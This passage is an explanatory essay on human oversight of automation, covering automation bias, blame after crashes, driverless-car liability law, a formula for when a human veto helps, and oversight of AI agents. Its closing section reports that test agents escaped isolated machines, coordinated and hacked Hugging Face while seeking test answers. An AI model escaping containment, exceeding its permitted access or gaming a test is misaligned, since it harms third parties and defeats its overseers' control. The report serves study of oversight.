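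There is some support for having operators regularly do the work by hand. Bainbridge proposed letting them control the process manually for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. In a later experiment by Parasuraman's group, people who monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes mid-session were better at spotting the program's failures afterwards, because they had just been reminded what a fault looked like. This reminder is a different benefit from keeping up skills over a career, which no experiment of an hour or two can test.

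Reducing false alarms helps because people learn to ignore or switch off a device that gives too many. But the usual way to do this is to make the device less sensitive, so it misses more real dangers. Uber's engineers made a trade-off of this sort when they delayed emergency braking by a second. Better sensors can reduce false alarms without missing more dangers, but they cost more.

Adding a second person is often a weaker safeguard than it seems. Suppose each of two people catches half of a machine's errors. If they work independently, together they catch three-quarters. If both rely on the same display and miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. When Skitka, Mosier and colleagues put students in pairs, the pairs were misled by the computer's mistakes about as often as students working alone. The second person therefore needs a separate source of information, as the officers of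 June 1980 had, and should preferably reach a view before hearing the first person's.

The meta-analyses suggest a more basic change: no longer asking people to re-decide everything the machine has decided. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers had given the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The results were slightly positive, but three experiments were too few to mean much. By 2026 they had more such studies and found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work. The studies differed in other ways too, so the division may not be the cause. But dividing the work would give the person a task to practice regularly, such as checking the hotel guest's story by telephone while the software looks for patterns in the reviews.

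## Who is blamed when control is shared?

Experiments on monitoring suggest that people who supervise a reliable machine will eventually miss one of its errors. If somebody dies as a result, the supervisor is usually the easiest person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if he had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

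### The nearest human

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators directly how much water was left, so they judged by a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed "Human Error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

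Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots also pushes blame onto the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has by definition not malfunctioned, so the pilot is left with the blame.

She also describes a case where the operators weren't blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its operators couldn't see that anything was wrong. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident makes the news immediately.

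She was writing about public opinion, mostly in the United States, and did not address legal liability. But she suspected that opinion influences formal judgments too. Several courts have now ruled on accidents of this kind.

### Drivers

The Uber crash in Tempe fits her claim best. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years' probation.

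Vasquez had more control than Elish's term implies, since she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But Uber had removed safeguards that might have compensated for her inattention, including a second operator. The difference in treatment is probably due partly to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. Dozens of people at Uber each contributed a small part to the dangerous decision, whereas a camera filmed Vasquez looking down.

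In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light and killed two people. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter but didn't charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest and got probation.

Civil juries can divide fault by percentage. In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Tesla went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla.

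The jury valued the harm at $129 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's third of that was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant's own conduct. More than four-fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay therefore did not depend on how the jury divided the fault.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the two main criticisms of the design, that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't built for and that it did too little to make sure they paid attention. The plaintiffs also pointed to the company's claims about Autopilot and suggested that it had deleted data from the crash. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control.

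The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In September the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

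The verdict is only limited evidence against Elish's claim, because the victims were bystanders. As the Marquette analysis notes, most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. If McGee had been the one injured, with injuries worth $10 million, and had sued Tesla, the same division of fault would have entitled him to $3.3 million in some states. In most states he would have received nothing, because their law bars a claim by someone who bears most of the fault.

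Two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023. Since the Florida verdict, the company has avoided further trials by settling at least four Autopilot lawsuits, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. It settled another in September 2026, over a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck in 2023 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Settlements compensate families sooner but leave no public finding about who was at fault.

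### Pilots and manufacturers

The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX flights and of Air France 447 died in the crashes, so courts could only try other people or companies.

In January 2021 American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the FAA about MCAS, the software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion and complied with the other terms of the agreement. About $1.8 billion of that went to Boeing's airline customers and $500 million to the victims' families.

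Prosecutors tried only one person, Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot. His job had included telling the FAA what pilots needed to know. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him how far they had extended MCAS, and that the government was making him a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

The case against the company took longer. In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge doubted this served the public interest, but he dismissed the charge in November.

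Boeing has paid billions of dollars without a conviction, and no senior executive has faced trial. This outcome doesn't fit Elish's claim very well, though it is a poor one for anyone who wanted individuals held responsible for the crashes. In lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted that the aircraft had been unsafe and that it owed the families compensation. Forkner is the closest match to Elish's claim, since he was a mid-level employee who had not designed the software, but the jury acquitted him.

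French judges have disagreed about flight 447. In April 2023 a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter because prosecutors hadn't proved that the companies' mistakes caused the crash. It still held them liable in civil law, according to *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026). The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they appealed and later called for convictions.

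On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", as reported in AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Airbus had underestimated the danger of icing in its speed sensors and failed to inform crews properly. Air France had not trained its pilots for this sensor failure or told them enough about it. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that "nothing can be held against" the pilots and that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which they acted.

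Elish had used this flight as an example of a moral crumple zone, because American news reports in 2012 concentrated on the pilots' confusion and mentioned the faulty sensors much lower down. Her account of the coverage still stands, but the appeal court reached the opposite conclusion. According to the Associated Press's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026), the French pilots' union welcomed the ruling, while Airbus and Air France said they would appeal. The convictions may therefore be overturned.

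"Solely and entirely" also goes further than the evidence on the pilots. Other crews who lost their speed readings had stayed close to their flight path, so the sensors and the training don't fully explain the long climb. The court didn't need to clear the pilots to convict the companies, since a company can be guilty of manslaughter even if a pilot also made a mistake.

Each company was fined €225,000, the legal maximum. Airbus took in about €69 billion in 2024, which is more than €225,000 every two minutes. The father of one victim wanted the people who were executives at the time to go to prison, but the case concerned only the companies.

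These cases are famous, so they can't show how often operators take the blame in ordinary ones. They do suggest that Elish was right about timing. The police chief in Tempe pointed to the operator within days of the crash. The judges in Paris ruled 17 years after the first headlines, with years of technical evidence to draw on.

### Moving responsibility off the driver

Legislators can also decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Older road law is an obstacle, because two international treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. *Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) describes an amendment to one of them that still counts a driver as able to control the car if he can override its automatic systems or switch them off. Smith points out that being able to control a car differs from controlling it. A driver asleep beside an off switch has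 the ability to control the car but isn't using it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes much further. It distinguishes the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") from the company that vouches for the car (the "authorised self-driving entity"). While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge can't be guilty of an offence arising from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The company must keep the car driving to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and regulators can fine it or withdraw its authorisation if it fails.

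| Arrangement | Who answers for the driving | What the human still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, person in the driving seat | The authorised company | Insure and maintain the car, and take over when it asks |
| Britain, no one in charge on board | The authorised company, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey | Passengers have no driving duties |
| Germany, Level 3 | The person at the wheel is legally still the driver, though he may turn his attention away | Take over on request, or when it is obvious that he must |
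| Germany, Level 4 | The owner pays for damage regardless of fault | A technical supervisor must be ready to approve manoeuvres or switch the car off |

A weakness of the British immunity is that it can end before the user-in-charge understands what is happening. After the car signals for a takeover, the user becomes responsible again when the allotted time runs out. The Act tries to limit this problem by making regulators decide whether the time is long enough, but the takeover experiments showed that a few people need far longer than average.

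Parliament also addressed the complaint that executives escape blame. A company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds safety information from them, and the offence is more serious if somebody then dies or is seriously injured. The law targets the kind of conduct prosecutors alleged against Boeing. Most of the Act is not yet in force, so British courts have had no chance to test the immunity. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring in the full Act in the second half of 2027.

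Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars requires a human technical supervisor, but his job is less demanding than the one Uber gave Vasquez. He doesn't have to watch each car continuously. If a car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops and proposes a manoeuvre, which he approves or refuses. The owner must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove whose mistake it was.

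This is a sensible division of work, but it doesn't remove the danger Elish describes. A supervisor who approves a bad manoeuvre based on poor video could still be prosecuted, and insurance can't protect him from a criminal sentence. He would be in a similar position to the Waymo agent who reportedly told a car, wrongly, that no children were near a school bus.

Some manufacturers have volunteered to take responsibility. In 2015 the head of Volvo promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, although it had no such car on sale. Mercedes said much the same about Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, provided that the driver used it properly. That condition leaves room for argument about what a driver should have noticed. Mercedes's promise also carried little financial risk, because the system worked mostly in slow motorway traffic and sold in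 small numbers.

### Requiring an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, and it generally requires two people to confirm a match by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it.

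These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. Even then, the duties won't directly govern the machines compared here, because cars and aircraft come under their own EU laws and the Act exempts military systems.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, criticized such requirements in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that the policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they can't do well. Wilson and colleagues quote him calling the policies "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. An agency that would never let a faulty program refuse benefits by itself might let it recommend refusals to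 a clerk. If the clerk approves nearly all the refusals, the applicants are little better off, and the agency can blame the clerk.

European law has sometimes given companies a reason to add a human to automated decisions, even if that person does little. The EU's data protection rules give people special rights over decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, also left out systems in which a human played a role. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed the gap in the data protection rules somewhat by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

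Defenders of oversight can answer that an accountable person has value even if he misses many errors. That person can listen to an applicant who says the computer has confused her with another woman, and can correct the mistake. The early proponents of meaningful human control also valued accountability. According to Smith, they asked for it together with adequate information and a positive action. People may also take more care when they expect to have to justify their decisions, as the students in Skitka and Mosier's experiment did.

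The reply works only if that person can really change the outcome. A clerk with three minutes per case and a target to meet is accountable only in name, and Article 14 would do little for her applicants if regulators checked only that she had an override button. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm and to show by experiment that its overseers catch errors before it relied on those overseers. That seems right. Applicants would still have somebody to talk to, and the official who approved the system would also have to answer for it, since he had more control over the result than the clerk.

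### After a nuclear launch

Almost none of this applies to nuclear weapons. The threat of a trial can make a carmaker more careful because the company expects to be in business when the case comes to court. A president with six minutes to decide has no time to consult a judge, and a large nuclear war might leave no court to hear the case. A president has little to fear from American law anyway. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents can't be prosecuted for using their core constitutional powers, which probably include command of the armed forces. International law can hold commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control, but enforcing it would require arresting them.

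Blame is more realistic after a false alarm, and it has tended to fall on the human operators, as Elish would expect. Newspapers blamed the November 1979 alarm on someone who had supposedly loaded the wrong tape. Stanislav Petrov got a reprimand for failing to keep up his logbook during the 1983 alarm. He later said that if his superiors had rewarded him, they would have had to punish the people responsible for the satellite system.

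## When does a human in the loop make a machine safer?

Having someone to blame for an accident doesn't make the accident less likely. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that the law regularly affects whether a human stays in the loop, often in ways that cause new problems. Whether that human prevents accidents depends on the job, and launching missiles, flying an airliner and driving a car differ in at least six ways that matter.

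| | Nuclear launch | Airliner | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About six minutes in the worst case, much longer if no attack is under way | A few seconds to a few minutes | Often less than two seconds |
| Real practice | Exercises and false alarms only | Routine flying on every trip, failures mostly in simulators | Daily for an ordinary driver, little for one who only watches |
| Can people undo the action? | No | Usually, with enough height | They can correct steering and braking, but not a collision |
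| Is there a safe stop? | Usually: don't launch | Not until it lands | Usually: brake or pull over |
| Is there an adversary? | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Failure data | False alarms, but no accidental nuclear war | Few crashes, all closely investigated | Many crashes, and hundreds of millions of driverless miles |

A person can prevent a machine's mistake from causing harm only if there is enough time to correct it. Boeing expected pilots to counter MCAS within about four seconds, and the alarm in Uber's test car sounded a fifth of a second before impact. When there is so little time, the most useful human decisions are the ones engineers make beforehand. More time doesn't guarantee a better decision. The crew of Air France 447 had over four minutes and never understood what was happening. But more time at least lets people ask questions before they decide, as a president can after an ambiguous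 warning, or a remote worker can when advising a stopped self-driving taxi.

Practice affects how well people use that time. The officers who assess missile warnings get some practice at doubting them, because odd readings arrive constantly, but a president gets almost none. John Hawley, the psychologist who studied the Patriot crews, wrote of a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation, according to Breaking Defense (2017). A crew in that position no longer does the work but still has to step in when the machine fails.

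If people can undo a machine's mistakes, they can let it act and correct it afterwards. Nobody can recall a missile, so any check has to come before the launch. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, applies the same reasoning to office work. It proposes human review only for high-stakes or irreversible actions, partly because people review badly when requests come too often.

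If a machine needs approval to act, it does nothing when the human doesn't answer, so whether to require approval should depend on whether the machine can safely stop. If a president never replies, the missiles stay in their silos and the submarines can still retaliate later. An autopilot that waited for approval of every correction would soon let the aircraft drift off course. A car can usually stop, but even that isn't always harmless. Waymo's stalled taxis blocked traffic in San Francisco.

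A warning system's past performance is a poorer guide when there is an adversary, because a hostile state might look for weaknesses that accidental causes of error, such as sunlight, may not have exposed. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, warns that an enemy could corrupt the data a machine learns from or feed it misleading inputs. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, describe how an enemy could also use commercial data to identify the people responsible for nuclear forces, then deceive or blackmail them through their own phones, which no employer monitors. Since both people and machines can be attacked, the presence of an enemy is a reason to have checks that an attacker would need to defeat separately, but not in itself a reason to prefer people to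 machines.

A company can find out whether a human makes a machine safer if it has enough data on failures. There are enough road crashes to calculate a crash rate for human drivers and compare Waymo's cars against it, though critics can dispute that benchmark. There is almost no comparable data for nuclear war. A long period without an accidental launch can't rule out a serious risk, or show whether replacing human officers with software would raise or lower it.

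### A test for a veto

Suppose a machine is about to act, and its designers are considering whether to let a person stop it. The machine is wrong with probability p. When it is wrong, the person catches the mistake with probability d and averts a harm H. When it is right, which happens with probability 1 − p, the person wrongly stops it with probability f, at a cost B. On average, the veto makes the machine safer if

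**p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × B**

The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the harm the person causes. The table calculates both sides for two imaginary systems. One launches missiles automatically when two independent sensors report an attack, unless a person refuses. The other is an emergency brake that needs the driver's approval. All inputs are illustrative and the units of harm are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

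| | Nuclear alarm | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance the machine is wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| d, chance the human catches it | 0.5 | 1 |
| H, harm averted | 100 | 1 |
| f, chance of a wrongful veto | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B, cost of a wrongful veto | 10 | 50 |
| Harm prevented, p × d × H | 25 | 0.1 |
| Harm caused, (1 − p) × f × B | 2.5 | 40.5 |

For the nuclear alarm, p is about 0.5, as in the earlier example where two good sensors agreed and the odds of a real attack were about even. H is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. B is the extra loss from failing to launch at once during a real attack. B is much smaller than H because the submarines could still retaliate and because launching doesn't stop the incoming warheads. The veto prevents ten times as much harm as it causes. The veto would still be worth having if the person caught only one false alarm in ten. If only one sensor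 raised the alarm, p would be about 0.999 and the ratio about 10,000 to 1.

With these numbers, a person who refused every launch would do even better. Both d and f would be 1, so the veto would prevent 50 units of harm and cause 5. The example is therefore a stronger argument for never launching on warning than for relying on human judgement. A defender of launch on warning has to argue that B is much larger, for example because an enemy who expected a refusal would be more likely to attack.

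In the braking example, by contrast, requiring the driver's approval causes about 400 times as much harm as it prevents. The car doesn't brake unless the driver responds, so a driver who does nothing blocks every false activation. But a driver who hasn't seen the obstacle won't approve necessary braking in time, which is why f is so high. A needless stop usually causes a jolt, with a small risk of a rear-end collision, while failing to brake when necessary causes a crash.

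Letting the car brake by itself, with the driver able to cancel, is much better than requiring the driver to approve braking first. If drivers cancelled half the false activations and only one in 100 of the correct ones, the veto would prevent 0.05 units of harm and cause 0.45. It would still do more harm than good, but by much less than an approval requirement would.

In May 2024 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a rule requiring new cars and other light vehicles to have a system that brakes if the driver hasn't, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. The rule also has a requirement on false activation, which limits the harm when the system brakes by mistake. Carmakers were to comply by September 2029, but litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have left the rule's timing and content uncertain, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) in *The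 Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

### Measuring the catch rate

Most people who argue about human oversight assume a value of d without measuring it. An unusually direct measurement comes from Claude Code, an AI agent that uses a language model to write and run computer code over many steps. It used to ask for permission before running most commands. Its maker, Anthropic, paid 1,053 testers to work with it and replaced one request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

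Anthropic was promoting the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it couldn't measure f. But the decline during a session fits the older experiments on monitoring, and the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too wide to blame entirely on careless testers.

The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, about 5 per cent. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. When a person backs up another safeguard, d should be the chance that the person catches what that safeguard misses, which can be much lower than the person's overall catch rate. For the same reason, d is low when the human sees only what the machine provides, as Breaking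 Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) points out about military commanders.

People seem to take more care when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a single command but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic. The rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch 39 per cent of bad ones, because some rejections may only reflect a difference in taste.

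### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the harm caused by waiting for a person's approval, but a car keeps moving while its driver decides whether to let it brake. A fuller version would add the harm from that delay to the right side every time the machine was correct and the person eventually agreed.

It also treats p as fixed, although an enemy may respond to how a country arranges its controls. If Russia expected an American president to hesitate, it might be more willing to attack, which would make an alarm more likely to be real. Automation could also make war more likely, because a country facing an automatic launcher might fear its errors and strike first in a crisis. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

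The formula starts with a machine proposing to act, so it doesn't cover a president who orders an unprovoked strike or a pilot who sets a descent into a mountain. It can cover such cases if the roles are swapped, so that p is the chance that the person is wrong and the machine has the veto. Automatic ground-collision avoidance passes this version of the test because it waits until a crash is nearly certain, so it rarely intervenes wrongly. But no computer can judge whether a president has good reason for a war, so other people have to check that decision.

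### Keep the human, remove the human or limit both

The case for keeping humans in charge is strongest for nuclear launch. Nobody can measure whether software would decide better, nobody can undo a launch, and wrongly refusing to launch is usually safer than wrongly launching. Shaw and colleagues say that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because new technology can corrupt the information people use to decide. The better response to that risk is to protect the president's sources of information rather than take away the president's decision.

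Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone has to judge an AI agent's work while it runs, because developers can't test every sequence of actions it might take. But they also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills that person needs. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and help overseers follow what the agent is doing, and employers to rotate overseers and train them to notice fatigue. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers need the motivation to do the job attentively, as well as an understanding of the system and the power to stop it.

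People who want to remove the human rely on measured performance. Their argument fits emergency braking and much of city driving, where Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues also support it, at least where the AI is better than the person. Giving a passenger a brake pedal would probably make a Waymo car more dangerous.

But those measurements apply only to the conditions in which they were taken. Despite Waymo's record on city streets, its cars entered construction zones on California's freeways. And when a car has no driver, remote staff and regulators still have work to do.

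Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, doubts that anyone can rely on either the human or the machine. His report *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers military technology in general. He expected complex and opaque systems to produce accidents whatever their owners intended, and judged keeping humans in the loop to be "of little and declining benefit". He also thought that nobody could reliably estimate the risks. Armed forces can't settle the matter by testing, as a carmaker might, because an enemy will try to do something the tests didn't include.

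Danzig therefore wants designers to build in safeguards from the start, since regaining control of a technology is very hard once a country depends on it. He told Breaking Defense that his model was the protections around nuclear weapons, from physical controls to arms control. He admitted that nuclear weapons were easier to contain, because they can't copy themselves or change their own code. His proposals include built-in off switches, outside teams that look for weaknesses, plans for recovering from accidents, and agreements with rivals to reduce the chance of mistakes.

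The Patriot shootings illustrate why a limit built into the machine can be better than an instruction to its crew. After a battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the Army ordered its batteries off automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, according to Breaking Defense, and a US Navy pilot died. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot accidents, the Vincennes shooting and two other military failures partly to the way officials and contractors developed the software. It argues that the design made the crews' mistakes likely.

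The airliner fits Danzig's approach best of the three machines. It can't stop in the air, its pilots sometimes lose track of what is happening, and its sensors sometimes fail. Envelope protection limits what the pilot can command, and Boeing's changes to MCAS limit what the computer can command, so the design doesn't rely on either always being right.

Limits can fail too. On Qantas Flight 72, a protection system responded to false data. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prefers simple limits. Her paper *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) credits conservative design and avoiding needlessly complex software in critical functions with helping to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) recommends first deciding whether a task should be automated at all.

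Officers monitoring for nuclear attack have rejected false data, so Danzig's low opinion of the human in the loop is too sweeping for nuclear warning. They could do this because designers had given them separate sensors and nothing in the system launched a missile while they were checking.

### AI agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on computers that should have been isolated from the internet. The agents got out, exchanged information with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to their test. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, after an internal alert the day before, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff could stop the tests, and did once they knew, but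 by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. One team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't recognise its significance. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the monitoring used in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but it suggests that automatic monitoring was the missing safeguard.

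By the measures in the comparison table, an agent combines some of the worst features of the other machines. It can act faster than anyone can read, and its overseer may approve hundreds of harmless steps before a dangerous one. People can usually stop it safely, but they can't make stolen data secret again. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents in July weren't malicious, yet they looked for ways around their restrictions much as an adversary would. Data on failures are accumulating, though a new model may fail differently from the one it replaces. Close supervision is still common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before intervention. Supervision this close will be hard to maintain as agents take on longer tasks. It makes more sense to restrict what an agent can reach, have software check each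 step, and save human attention for plans and irreversible actions. Anthropic found its automated check much better than its testers, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.
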